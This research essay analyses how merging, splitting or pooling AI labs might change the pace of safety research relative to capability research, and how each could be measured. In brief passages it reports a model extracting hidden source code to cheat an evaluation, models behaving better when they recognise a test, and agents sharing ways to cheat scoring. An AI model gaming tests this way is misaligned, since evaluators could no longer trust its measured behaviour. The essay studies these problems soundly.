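| Four separate laboratories, racing | 14.6 months | baseline |
| Merged, with the same share of computing on capability research | 8.8 months | 40% lower |
| Merged, and free to choose its pace | 69 months | 4.7 times as high |

A merged laboratory without rivals has the same incentives that the common rule creates, so it takes 69 months however many computers it has. If it has more computers, it uses a smaller share of them to keep the same pace. In this model, a merger's effect on relative speed depends far more on what the owners want than on how much computing power they have.

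The last row seems unrealistic for a real company. The common rule gives capability research less than a tenth of a percent of computing power, partly because the model leaves out income from customers and competition from abroad. A merged American company that feared a Chinese competitor might behave much more like the middle row.

The square-root relationship is assumed rather than measured. It also covers only computers, though a merger would pool people, code and unpublished know-how as well. If the four laboratories had been running many of the same experiments, their managers could cancel the duplicates, and the pace might more than double. The increase might be smaller if thousands of employees spent a year disagreeing about which software to keep.

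In the model, more computers don't speed up safety research, which makes the merger look worse. But Gan assumes that learning runs 1.5 times as fast when the share for safety quadruples. If quadrupling the amount of computing power had the same effect, relative speed in the middle row would fall by only 10%.

Competition can also cancel some of the benefit of more productive safety research. When Gan makes safety research 25% more productive, the three laboratories raise the share for capability research from 50% to 61%. By the square-root rule, that speeds up capability research by 11% at any given level of capability, so relative speed rises by 13% instead of 25%. If real companies respond like this, having safety researchers work together helps less than the earlier calculations suggest.

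In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study an industry with a fixed amount of resources, which is closer to a merger. Dividing those resources among more companies shifts some resources from safety to speed. In a large enough market, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers can help in some circumstances.

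Companies could also remove the reason to race without merging. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. A city where engineers often move between rivals might slightly weaken the reason to race, because leads wouldn't last as long. But findings that spread among American companies may also reach foreign ones, which the model doesn't cover.

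### Splitting a laboratory

A common worry is that splitting an AI lab in two speeds up advanced AI and so increases the risk. Anthropic's split from OpenAI prompted a question about this on the forum LessWrong, *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI lab into two…* The concern is that two groups that used to cooperate now compete, so both go faster while safety researchers elsewhere don't. Each group may also neglect its own safety work more than its capability work.

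The person who asked could think of several replies, including that people are less productive when a split separates them from their colleagues. Gan's square root gives a rough estimate of the loss from dividing the computers. Each half of a laboratory would move at 71% of the original pace, so the total supply of computing power would have to double before either half was as fast as the whole had been. That would be hard in most industries, but not in AI, where OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised enough money to grow far beyond the laboratory they came from. Nobody knows how much of that money investors would have given to a single company.

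Another reply is that competition may speed up straightforward engineering, such as training larger models, but make it less likely that someone stumbles on a new kind of AI. A split would then bring advanced AI closer if it needs only larger versions of current systems, but might delay it if it needs a breakthrough. Competition may also lead laboratories to stop publishing capability research sooner, which would slow everyone else down.

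Rivals might also compete on safety, because they expect regulation or want to attract good researchers. Events in September 2026 partly fit this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability development so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. Such statements are easy to make, though, and a careful company can't do much by itself. If one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring.

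The last reply is that OpenAI would have had competitors anyway, so it is better if one of them cares about safety. That is plausible, since Google DeepMind already existed. But it justifies a split only if the new company takes the place of a more careless one, rather than adding another competitor.

### A single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if every Western company working on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at nearly all mental work) joined one project. The companies would stop racing each other, and a single project could pause more easily. One reader added that if the project's researchers saw early signs of a model scheming against them, they could study the problem before going further, which is harder for a company with a rival close behind.

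Forethought doubts that the benefit would be large. Teams inside the project might still race, and governments could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition also gives companies a reason to examine one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A single project would have none of these incentives. But customers often can't tell which products are safer, and much of the harm from AI falls on other people, so competition probably rewards safety less reliably than it rewards capability.

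It's also unclear whether a single project would be faster than several. Pooling computers would speed it up, but bureaucracy and the loss of independent ideas would slow it down. China might also try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

A faster project could still be safer if it used its lead to pause. Suppose that separate Western companies would reach a dangerous level of capability in four years and Chinese companies in five. If pooling doubles the Western pace, the project reaches that level in two years and has three years for safety work before China catches up. But if China responds by pooling its own companies' computers, with the same effect, it gets there in two and a half years. The Western lead is then six months, compared with a year without any mergers.

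Forethought expects China to respond in some way like this. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that, in national races generally, a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. The usual argument for racing overlooks this effect because it treats the rival's choice as fixed.

Forethought thinks a single project would probably do more harm than good, but is very unsure. Its main reason is the fear that one project closely tied to the American government would hold too much power and could make a coup easier. This concern is separate from the speed of research, so someone could accept Forethought's conclusion and still think that a single project would raise relative speed.

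### When the Bell System broke up

Break-ups of dominant companies are rare, so there is little evidence about how they affect research. The best-known case is the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, which had a million employees and one of the most productive industrial laboratories in history. Bell controlled the local telephone networks and had refused to connect rivals' equipment and long-distance calls to them. In January 1982 it agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and the separation took effect two years later.

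*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared 232 narrow fields of technology in which Bell had often patented with 6,144 similar fields in which it had not. Patenting in the two groups followed the same trend until the announcement of the breakup. Afterwards, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from the comparison fields (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). The patents also covered a roughly 9% wider range of technologies.

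Other companies produced the increase, with about 63% of it coming from firms that already held patents and 37% from firms that had none. To estimate what happened to Bell itself, Watzinger and Schnitzer combined the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's record before the break-up. Measured against this combination, Bell's successors filed 24% fewer patents than the company had averaged before, but more of the patents that others cited most.

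Bell Labs seems to have concentrated on its better ideas once it faced competition. Before that, it sometimes suppressed them. A Bell engineer invented an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it secret because they thought customers who feared being recorded would make fewer calls.

The case is an imperfect guide to AI. The break-up separated a network from the businesses that depended on it, and much of the benefit came from opening that network to other companies. Splitting OpenAI would not open up a comparable network. Separating a cloud computing company from its AI laboratory would be a closer match, since AI companies that rent computers from a rival depend on it much as equipment makers depended on Bell. For a split into direct competitors, Watzinger and Schnitzer point to IG Farben, a German chemical company whose 1952 break-up another economist has studied.

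The Bell study also measures all innovation in telecommunications, where nobody was trying to keep safety research ahead of other research. If splitting an AI company sped up capability research by 19% and left safety research unchanged, the speed of safety research relative to capability research would fall by 16%. Watzinger and Schnitzer count more innovation as the benefit of the break-up, but it could be the main drawback of breaking up an AI company.

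#### Inventors at large companies

A dominant company can also hire researchers one at a time. In *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023) followed the careers of more than 760,000 American inventors. Inventors hired by large, established firms earned 12.6% more and produced 6% to 11% less innovation than those hired by young firms. They theorize that an established company may pay well for an inventor whose idea threatens its business, and then leave the idea unused.

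NBER's *Patterns of Inventor Employment and Creative Output* defines an established firm as one that is more than 21 years old and has at least 1,000 employees, and a young firm as one that is five years old or less. Google is clearly established. OpenAI's age puts it between the two groups, and Anthropic still counted as young well after it had passed 1,000 employees. The study's findings therefore apply more to researchers who join Google than to those who join OpenAI or Anthropic. The study also measures output in patents, which miss whatever a company keeps secret.

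The relative speed of capability and safety research depends partly on which ideas go unused. A frontier company in a close race can hardly shelve a method that makes its models better. A merged company without rivals could, which would slow capability research, but it could also shelve a safer design that would make its existing models obsolete.

### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 is the closest thing AI has to a test of a large merger. It put the two laboratories' researchers, software and computing power under one management and ended their rivalry. Because Google already owned both, the number of competing companies stayed the same, so the merger might show something about the effects of pooling but almost nothing about competition between companies.

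Even the effect of pooling is hard to measure. The merged laboratory released its first Gemini models in December 2023, eight months after the merger. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave Google a strong reason to hurry with or without a merger. Estimating what two separate laboratories would have achieved would require constructing an artificial Google from data on similar companies, as Watzinger and Schnitzer did for Bell. But there are only a few such companies, and ChatGPT changed their plans too.

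The publication record doesn't show whether concentrating researchers speeds capability progress more than safety work either. Google DeepMind published less research after the merger, which may mean that its work slowed or only that it became more secretive. The safety share of its papers rose slightly, but that doesn't show whether safety research became faster.

The merger shows that two big laboratories with different habits can combine and remain competitive. This is a reason to take seriously the idea that other mergers would speed up capability research, though it doesn't establish how large the gain would be.

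### A joint laboratory for safety

Governments or companies could also merge only the safety research and leave the companies separate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) discusses an international safety project modelled on large scientific collaborations such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The project would have its own computing power and access to the companies' models. It would give safety researchers a large group of colleagues without doing the same for capability researchers.

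Ho and co-authors worry that the project could draw safety researchers away from frontier companies. Suppose that moving to its larger group makes a researcher 17% more productive, as in the earlier examples, but also means they can no longer study unreleased models or talk to the engineers who train them. If that lost access reduces their output by more than about 15%, they end up producing less than before. The reduction might be zero for a theorist but could be nearly total for someone who tests the company's own monitors.

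Some safety work, such as objecting to a release, has to be done inside the company. Managers might also cut their own safety teams, arguing that the joint laboratory is handling safety. Part-time posts at both places would reduce these problems, but a company may not want its staff to spend half the week with its rivals' employees.

Recent decisions have moved towards cooperation but have not created such a laboratory. In September 2026 the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings about safety standards. The accord is voluntary, and Gan points out that it sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop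 the tools needed to slow frontier AI. A joint laboratory could be one way to organise that effort.

Competition law might make an agreement on speed harder to reach than an agreement to share research. Lawyers have warned that the companies' meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. Under American law, courts weigh the benefits of a qualifying joint research venture against its harm to competition, so a shared safety laboratory would have a reasonable chance of being legal. Its effect on the relative speed of capability and safety progress would depend largely on whom it hired. If it recruited from universities and small groups, and worked on subjects the companies have neglected, such as limiting the harm that a misaligned system can do, it would take little away from the safety research that has to happen inside the companies.

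## How the relative speed could be measured

Testing whether concentration changes relative speed requires measuring how concentrated each field is and how fast it progresses. Concentration is fairly easy to calculate if it is known where the researchers work. Capability progress has decent public measures. Safety progress is much harder to measure, and this is the main difficulty in answering the question.

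### Two indices of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of a field's researchers who work in its few largest organisations. Suppose 100 researchers work in five laboratories of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 people. The three largest employ 80% of them. The share would still be 80% if those three had 27, 27 and 26 people, although no laboratory would then dominate the field.

The Herfindahl index distinguishes between these cases. It is the sum of the squared shares:

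H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The field with one dominant laboratory has an index of 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.32, and the more even field has an index of about 0.23. The index is 1 if everyone works in one organisation and 1/n if everyone is split equally among n organisations, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized organisations that would be just as concentrated. This is 3.1 for the uneven field and 4.3 for the more even one. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two shares, so merging the laboratories with 50 and 20 people would raise the uneven field's index by 0.20 to 0.52.

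Multiplying the index by the number of researchers gives the size of the average researcher's group, which is 32 people in the uneven field. If every laboratory doubled its staff, the index would stay at 0.32, but the average group would grow to 64. Spillovers depend on group size, so a study needs to record both numbers.

The index is about 0.47 for the 1,527 company papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, roughly what it would be if two companies had each published half of them. But that mostly reflects how much Google DeepMind publishes, and an index based on the number of researchers could be much lower.

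Concentration needs separate indices for organisations and cities. If a London laboratory merges with one in California and nobody moves, only the index for organisations rises.

### Comparing two kinds of progress

In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) propose that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. They think safety has fallen far behind. But the line's slope depends on the units on each axis, and the two kinds of progress have no common unit.

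A study of researcher concentration can compare each field's speed with its own past speed, which avoids the need for a common unit of progress. If capability research becomes twice as fast as it used to be and safety research 1.5 times as fast, the speed of safety research relative to capability research has fallen by 25%.

This only works if equal steps on each scale represent equal amounts of progress. Suppose the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards falls from 10% to 5% in one year and to 2.5% in the next. Measured in percentage points, progress has slowed by half. Measured in halvings, it has been steady. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, describe a scale that treats the two years alike, called nines of reliability:

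number of nines = −log₁₀(probability of failure)

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Each halving of the failure rate adds 0.3 nines. The scale suits dangers where even one failure in a thousand is too many, but it would exaggerate progress on a minor fault that people can tolerate occasionally.

### Capability progress

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR estimates how long each test task takes a skilled person, has the model attempt many tasks, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Relying on a report in The Information,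 Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year.

Cheating by models can distort the results. METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating attempts, which included extracting hidden source code that revealed an expected answer.

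The tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian news site iXBT, reports some of OpenAI's figures. The company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They therefore probably succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person two or three hours, a small fraction of a working week.

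The rate of growth matters more for relative speed than the level does, and the two sources disagree less about the rate. In March, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. They now do better than that on tasks twice as long, so their horizon has more than doubled. But Naam points out that the horizon for an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart would suggest. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. An estimate of how fast capability grows therefore depends on the tasks and the success rate required.

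The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of almost seven points, or about half a year of progress at the current rate. A study that used the index could easily miss the effect of a merger that sped up one company by a few weeks.

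The two measures also give different dates for when progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in Epoch's index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Someone studying a merger in the summer of 2024 might therefore find that capability research sped up before the merger if they used the index, but after it if they used the time horizon.

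Public scores also reflect when companies release models rather than when researchers make discoveries. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, somewhat faster than the public one. Anthropic estimated in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model that its progress had become 1.7 times as fast, while METR, using Anthropic's index, got 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. METR adds that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison years.

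A company can improve a model by buying more chips, so even a perfect index of capability would not isolate the speed of research. A study of how concentrating researchers affects that speed should measure how much they can improve a model with a fixed amount of computing power. Competitions such as the NanoGPT Speedrun, in which entrants try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, measure this kind of progress on a small scale.

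### Four candidates for measuring safety progress

Papers and staff are the easiest things to count, and anyone can count papers from past years by the same rules. But these counts measure effort rather than progress, so if the safety field doubled its staff and learned nothing, its pace would appear to have doubled.

A better candidate is the rate of unwanted behaviour among models of equal capability. Suppose that a large model from 2025 and a small one from 2026 both score 150 on Epoch's index, but the older model complies with 8% of dangerous requests and the newer one with 2%. Greater capability can't explain this improvement of 0.6 nines. It might come from better safety research, but it might also come from a company that only then started using a method from 2023. The measure also leaves out behaviour that nobody has thought to test, and a model may behave better than usual when it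 recognises a test.

This measure is the most likely to produce comparable data over time, because anyone can still run old downloadable models on new tests. Much of the data already exists. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) published the answers and scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Comparisons are harder for models offered only online, because the companies that offer them can withdraw them.

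Another approach is to plant flaws in models and measure what share of them auditors find. One team might train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and another would look for it without knowing what it is. The planted flaws also help estimate how many real ones remain. If auditors find 12 of 20 planted flaws and 9 real ones, and the two kinds are equally hard to find, the model probably has about 15 real flaws, 6 of them undiscovered.

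Planted flaws may not be as hard to find as real ones, because people can only plant flaws they have thought of. The results are also imprecise. With 20 flaws, a 60% success rate has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 11 percentage points, so an improvement from 60% to 70% in a year could easily be luck. A fair comparison between years would require giving auditors models they had not seen, with flaws as hard to find as the previous year's. Even a high success rate would show only that auditors can detect problems, not that the company can correct them.

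The delay between the discovery of a risk and a working remedy is the measure closest to what people want to know, because it includes the time taken to fix the problem. But calculating it only from solved problems makes the delay look too short. Suppose researchers identified five risks 30 months ago and found remedies for three of them after 6, 12 and 18 months. The average delay for those three is 12 months, but this leaves out the two hardest problems, which are still unsolved. The median for all five is 18 months. Leaving out unsolved problems also makes recent progress look faster, since any risk discovered last year that already has a remedy must have had a short delay.

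To measure the delay between discovering a risk and remedying it, people would also have to agree on when the risk was discovered and what counts as a remedy. A method that stops current attacks on a model's safeguards may fail against new ones a month later. A researcher who wanted to track these delays over time, or the results of audits with planted flaws, would probably have to compile most of the data from scratch.

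### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Many companies report safety progress through benchmark scores, which may rise simply because models have become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

The study collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It put the benchmarks on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. The study then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking.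 A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

In the table, a higher score on each benchmark always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
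| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

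For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, so a company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model. Models did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge as they became more capable, so safety researchers had to make progress just to keep those results from getting worse.

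The choice of formula can also turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Suppose one model always says 60% and is right 60% of the time, while another always says 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, so the more accurate model looks much better. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score but only a 20.1% correlation with calibration error alone.

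These results describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the relationships may have changed since. The sample is also small. Two unrelated rankings of 26 models will have a correlation above 39% or below −39% about one time in 20, so the result for jailbreaks could be chance. And a high correlation doesn't prove that capability causes safety, because the richest companies may spend more on both.

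The correlations don't establish Ren and colleagues' further conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for safety research. If benchmarks of human preference mostly measure capability, they may just be poor tests of what alignment theorists worry about.

#### Testing a method instead of a model

Hendrycks and Mazeika, who also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, had earlier proposed a test for individual safety methods. A researcher measures how much a method improves performance on a safety goal, such as detecting unusual inputs, and how much it improves general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. A method that improves safety and leaves capability almost unchanged is clearly differential progress. If a method improves both, its effect on overall risk is uncertain.

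This test is better suited to measuring the speed of safety research because it compares the same model with and without the method, so any improvement must come from the method, not from a bigger model or a richer company. Adding up the gains from each year's new methods would give a rough measure of pace, although gains from two methods that fix the same problem shouldn't count twice.

Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted safety researchers to avoid advancing capabilities at all if possible. One objection is that some safety problems can only be studied with more capable models. They replied that researchers have plenty of other problems to work on, and that the rest of the field will supply better models anyway. This reply will not much reassure people who think the most serious dangers appear only in advanced systems.

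Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule to keep the model constant would last. Early image recognition research used measures of safety that adjusted for differences in capability, but later researchers drifted away from them. Ren's group prefers benchmarks designed to exclude capability.

#### Later tests of the tests

Desai and colleagues examined whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing agree. Capability benchmarks agree strongly, even when they are supposed to measure different abilities. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often rank models quite differently. One version of a popular bias benchmark ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests, and its score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

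Capability has a widely used index and safety doesn't, partly because safety benchmarks correlate less with one another. A single number can summarise 37 capability benchmarks because a model that does well on one usually does well on the rest. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the *Safetywashing* data and finds that most of the safety benchmarks that passed its test barely correlate, and only the three jailbreak benchmarks clearly do. An average across these safety benchmarks would mostly reflect which ones were included, so a study of relative speed should report several kinds of safety separately.

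Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared benchmarks for AI agents. In one, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested. They also thought at first that models better at avoiding false alarms were worse at refusing harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 among seven models but 0.02 among 18. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the samples had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Researchers studying concentration could easily make the same mistake, because they have only a handful of frontier companies to compare.

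Some evidence suggests that safety research has an effect separate from that of capability gains. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that capability and safety gains are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would have. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which reviews 210 benchmarks, argues that the field has neglected the methods other industries use to estimate risk. Those industries usually estimate how likely an accident is, but few AI benchmarks allow this.

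### Making promises when productivity is unknown

Governments may have to act before anyone has good measurements. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling. To keep a rival country from catching up, the regulator also wants to promise that no advance in capability will arrive more than a year late. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

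In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would carry 57 times the acceptable risk without any safety research, so researchers have to halve the risk almost six times. If safety research gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the work takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, which is 18 months of development at full speed plus 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the delay limit.

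Gan also describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. All computing power goes to safety research for a year, and capability research then follows its original path a year late. Since computing power quadruples during that year, capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. If productivity is between 57% and 69% of the assumed value, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work.

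The regulator therefore needs only a lower limit on productivity, which should be easier to establish than an exact figure. The higher that limit is, the less customers lose from the promises. If the regulator can rule out only values below 69%, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years under the policy. If it can rule out anything below the assumed value, they lose 4.1%.

A regulator with no lower limit could instead fix how companies divide their computing power, which makes the delay predictable but leaves the risk unknown. If safety research achieved nothing, one such rule in Gan's scenario would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with dangerous models and gain no protection.

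The assumed productivity comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from data, so the percentages are only illustrative. The model also assumes that what researchers learn from early AI models protects against later ones. The required productivity is higher if much of that knowledge goes out of date.

### Following researchers through a merger or a move

The most direct way to estimate the effect of concentration is to follow individual capability and safety researchers as their groups suddenly grow or shrink. Mergers could be useful because they change which organisation researchers work for but may leave everyone in the same city. New research hubs could be useful too, because they bring people together without changing their employers, and mass departures could be used to study the people who stay.

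For each researcher and year, the study would record output and group size and fit this equation:

ln(output) = person + field and year + k × ln(group size) + d × safety × ln(group size)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and "safety" is 1 for a safety researcher and 0 for a capability researcher. The "person" term accounts for some people always producing more than others. The "field and year" term accounts for anything that speeds up a whole field at once, such as better AI assistants. The number k is the spillover elasticity for capability research, and d is how much higher or lower the elasticity is for safety research. Since d is also the exponent in the formula for relative speed, the study would estimate that exponent directly.

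Suppose a hub makes both safety and capability groups ten times as large, and output then rises by 12% among safety researchers and 17% among capability researchers, compared with similar researchers elsewhere. The elasticity of output with respect to group size is then 0.049 for safety and 0.068 for capabilities. The difference, d, is −0.019, and the speed of safety work relative to capability work falls by 4%.

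To measure output, experts could rate each person's best work of the year, published or unpublished, without knowing who did it or when. For safety methods, the study could also use the test Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed and record each method's effect on both safety and capability.

#### Self-selection, secrecy and new labels

As with Moretti's inventors, people who move to a hub may already have been growing more productive before they moved. Records from several years before the move would help to show this, but a lottery would be better. If a hub has more suitable applicants than desks, it can draw names and compare everyone who was offered a desk with everyone who wasn't. People who turn the offer down have to be counted in the offered group, because leaving them out would reintroduce self-selection.

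The researchers who go through a merger or a mass departure are not chosen at random. People who leave a company together have usually fallen out with it, and the same conflict may make those who stay work less well. A merger can also affect the comparison group, since rival companies may speed up in response.

Companies may become more secretive just when measurement matters most, such as after a merger, and only their internal records could correct for this. Outside evaluators working inside companies could rate unpublished projects and publish only the totals for each field, but companies may object even to that, judging by METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic.

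Researchers and managers can also change what they call their work. Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons: people assume that anything by a well-known safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and applicants want safety grants. If a merged company with 1,000 capability projects and 100 safety projects relabels 20 of the capability projects as safety, safety output seems to rise by 20% and capability output to fall by 2%. Safety's relative speed then seems to rise by 22%, although the work hasn't changed. The study should therefore classify researchers before the event and keep to that classification. Independent raters can then judge whether someone has really changed fields.

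#### Too few safety researchers

Even a well-designed study would probably have too few people. Moretti's estimate for inventors had a standard error of 0.0139, with 109,846 inventors in the data. If the standard error depends on the square root of the sample size, a study of 1,000 safety researchers would have one of

0.0139 × √(109,846 / 1,000) ≈ 0.15

In the invented examples of relative speed, the fields differed by about 0.03. The study could not detect a difference that small, because it is only a fifth of this standard error.

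The next table shows the smallest difference in elasticity that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting, and how much that difference would change relative speed if both fields became ten times as concentrated. It assumes the elasticity for capability research is known exactly.

| Safety researchers in the study | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference | Effect on relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
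| 620 (the September 2025 count) | 0.19 | 0.52 | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 2.6 times |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 35% |
| 109,846 (Moretti's sample) | 0.014 | 0.039 | 9% |
| 185,000 | 0.011 | 0.030 | 7% |

The study would need about 300 times as many safety researchers as in the 2025 count to detect a difference of 0.03. Even if it included the whole field, it could reliably detect only an effect that more than tripled relative speed or cut it to less than a third.

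This is a rough guide, because precision also depends on how much group sizes change. Most inventors' clusters grow or shrink gradually, while a hub might make someone's group ten times as large at once. If a lottery moved 500 of 1,000 safety researchers into groups ten times as large, and the logarithm of yearly output had a standard deviation of 0.7, so that people commonly differed by a factor of two, the standard error would be about 0.02. That is much smaller than 0.15 but still too large to detect a difference of 0.03 reliably, and no funder could move half the field by lottery.

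A real merger would probably do worse. A thousand people in the same merger share new managers and office politics, so they provide much less information than a thousand people who go through separate events. Several mergers would help more than one very large one.

A survey could give a quick but weak indication. iXBT reports that OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their AI coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's members or 30% of its computing power. A similar survey could ask safety and capability researchers what they would give up to keep working near their colleagues. But a theorist who hardly uses computing power would lose little by giving up 30% of it, so the question should use something both groups value equally, such as salary. People may also value their colleagues' company more than its effect on their research.

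### Experiments with AI agents

Using AI agents in place of human researchers avoids the shortage of people, because the same experiment can be run hundreds of times. The experiment should keep the number of agents constant and change only how they are grouped. For example, ten agents could attempt a safety task and a capability task, working separately in one version and sharing their results in another. If sharing helps more on the safety task than on the capability task, concentration raises the relative speed of safety work, at least for these agents and tasks.

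If the results of identical runs typically differ by about 30%, detecting a difference of 0.03 between the elasticities would take about 600 runs of each of the four combinations, or 2,400 in total. With each agent working 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 2,400 runs with ten agents each would cost about $600,000, not counting the chips. That is expensive but possible, unlike recruiting 185,000 safety researchers.

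The capability and safety tasks have to match in everything except their field. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments rated for quality. Comparing these two would mostly show the difference between a task with a clear score and one without, even though the speedrun is typical capability research and judging arguments resembles some theoretical safety work. A fairer pair would give agents half an hour of training time per attempt, either to make a small model less sycophantic or to make it better at mathematics. Another pair could be two open-ended questions, one from each field, with experts grading the answers.

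Results can vary widely between tasks within a field. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and testing models. A single pair of tasks could therefore give a precise answer that applies only to those tasks. Spreading the 2,400 runs over 60 pairs, with ten runs of each combination per pair, would be better. The experimenters would also have to look for cheating in both fields, since agents that share results can share a way to cheat the scoring.

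If safety research has less feedback than capability research, matching tasks so that their feedback is equally clear removes one of the main reasons to expect a difference between the fields. The experiment should therefore include both matched pairs and a sample of ordinary tasks from each field, in the proportions in which researchers do them. The matched pairs would show whether the subject itself matters, and the ordinary tasks would show whether concentration changes relative speed in practice.

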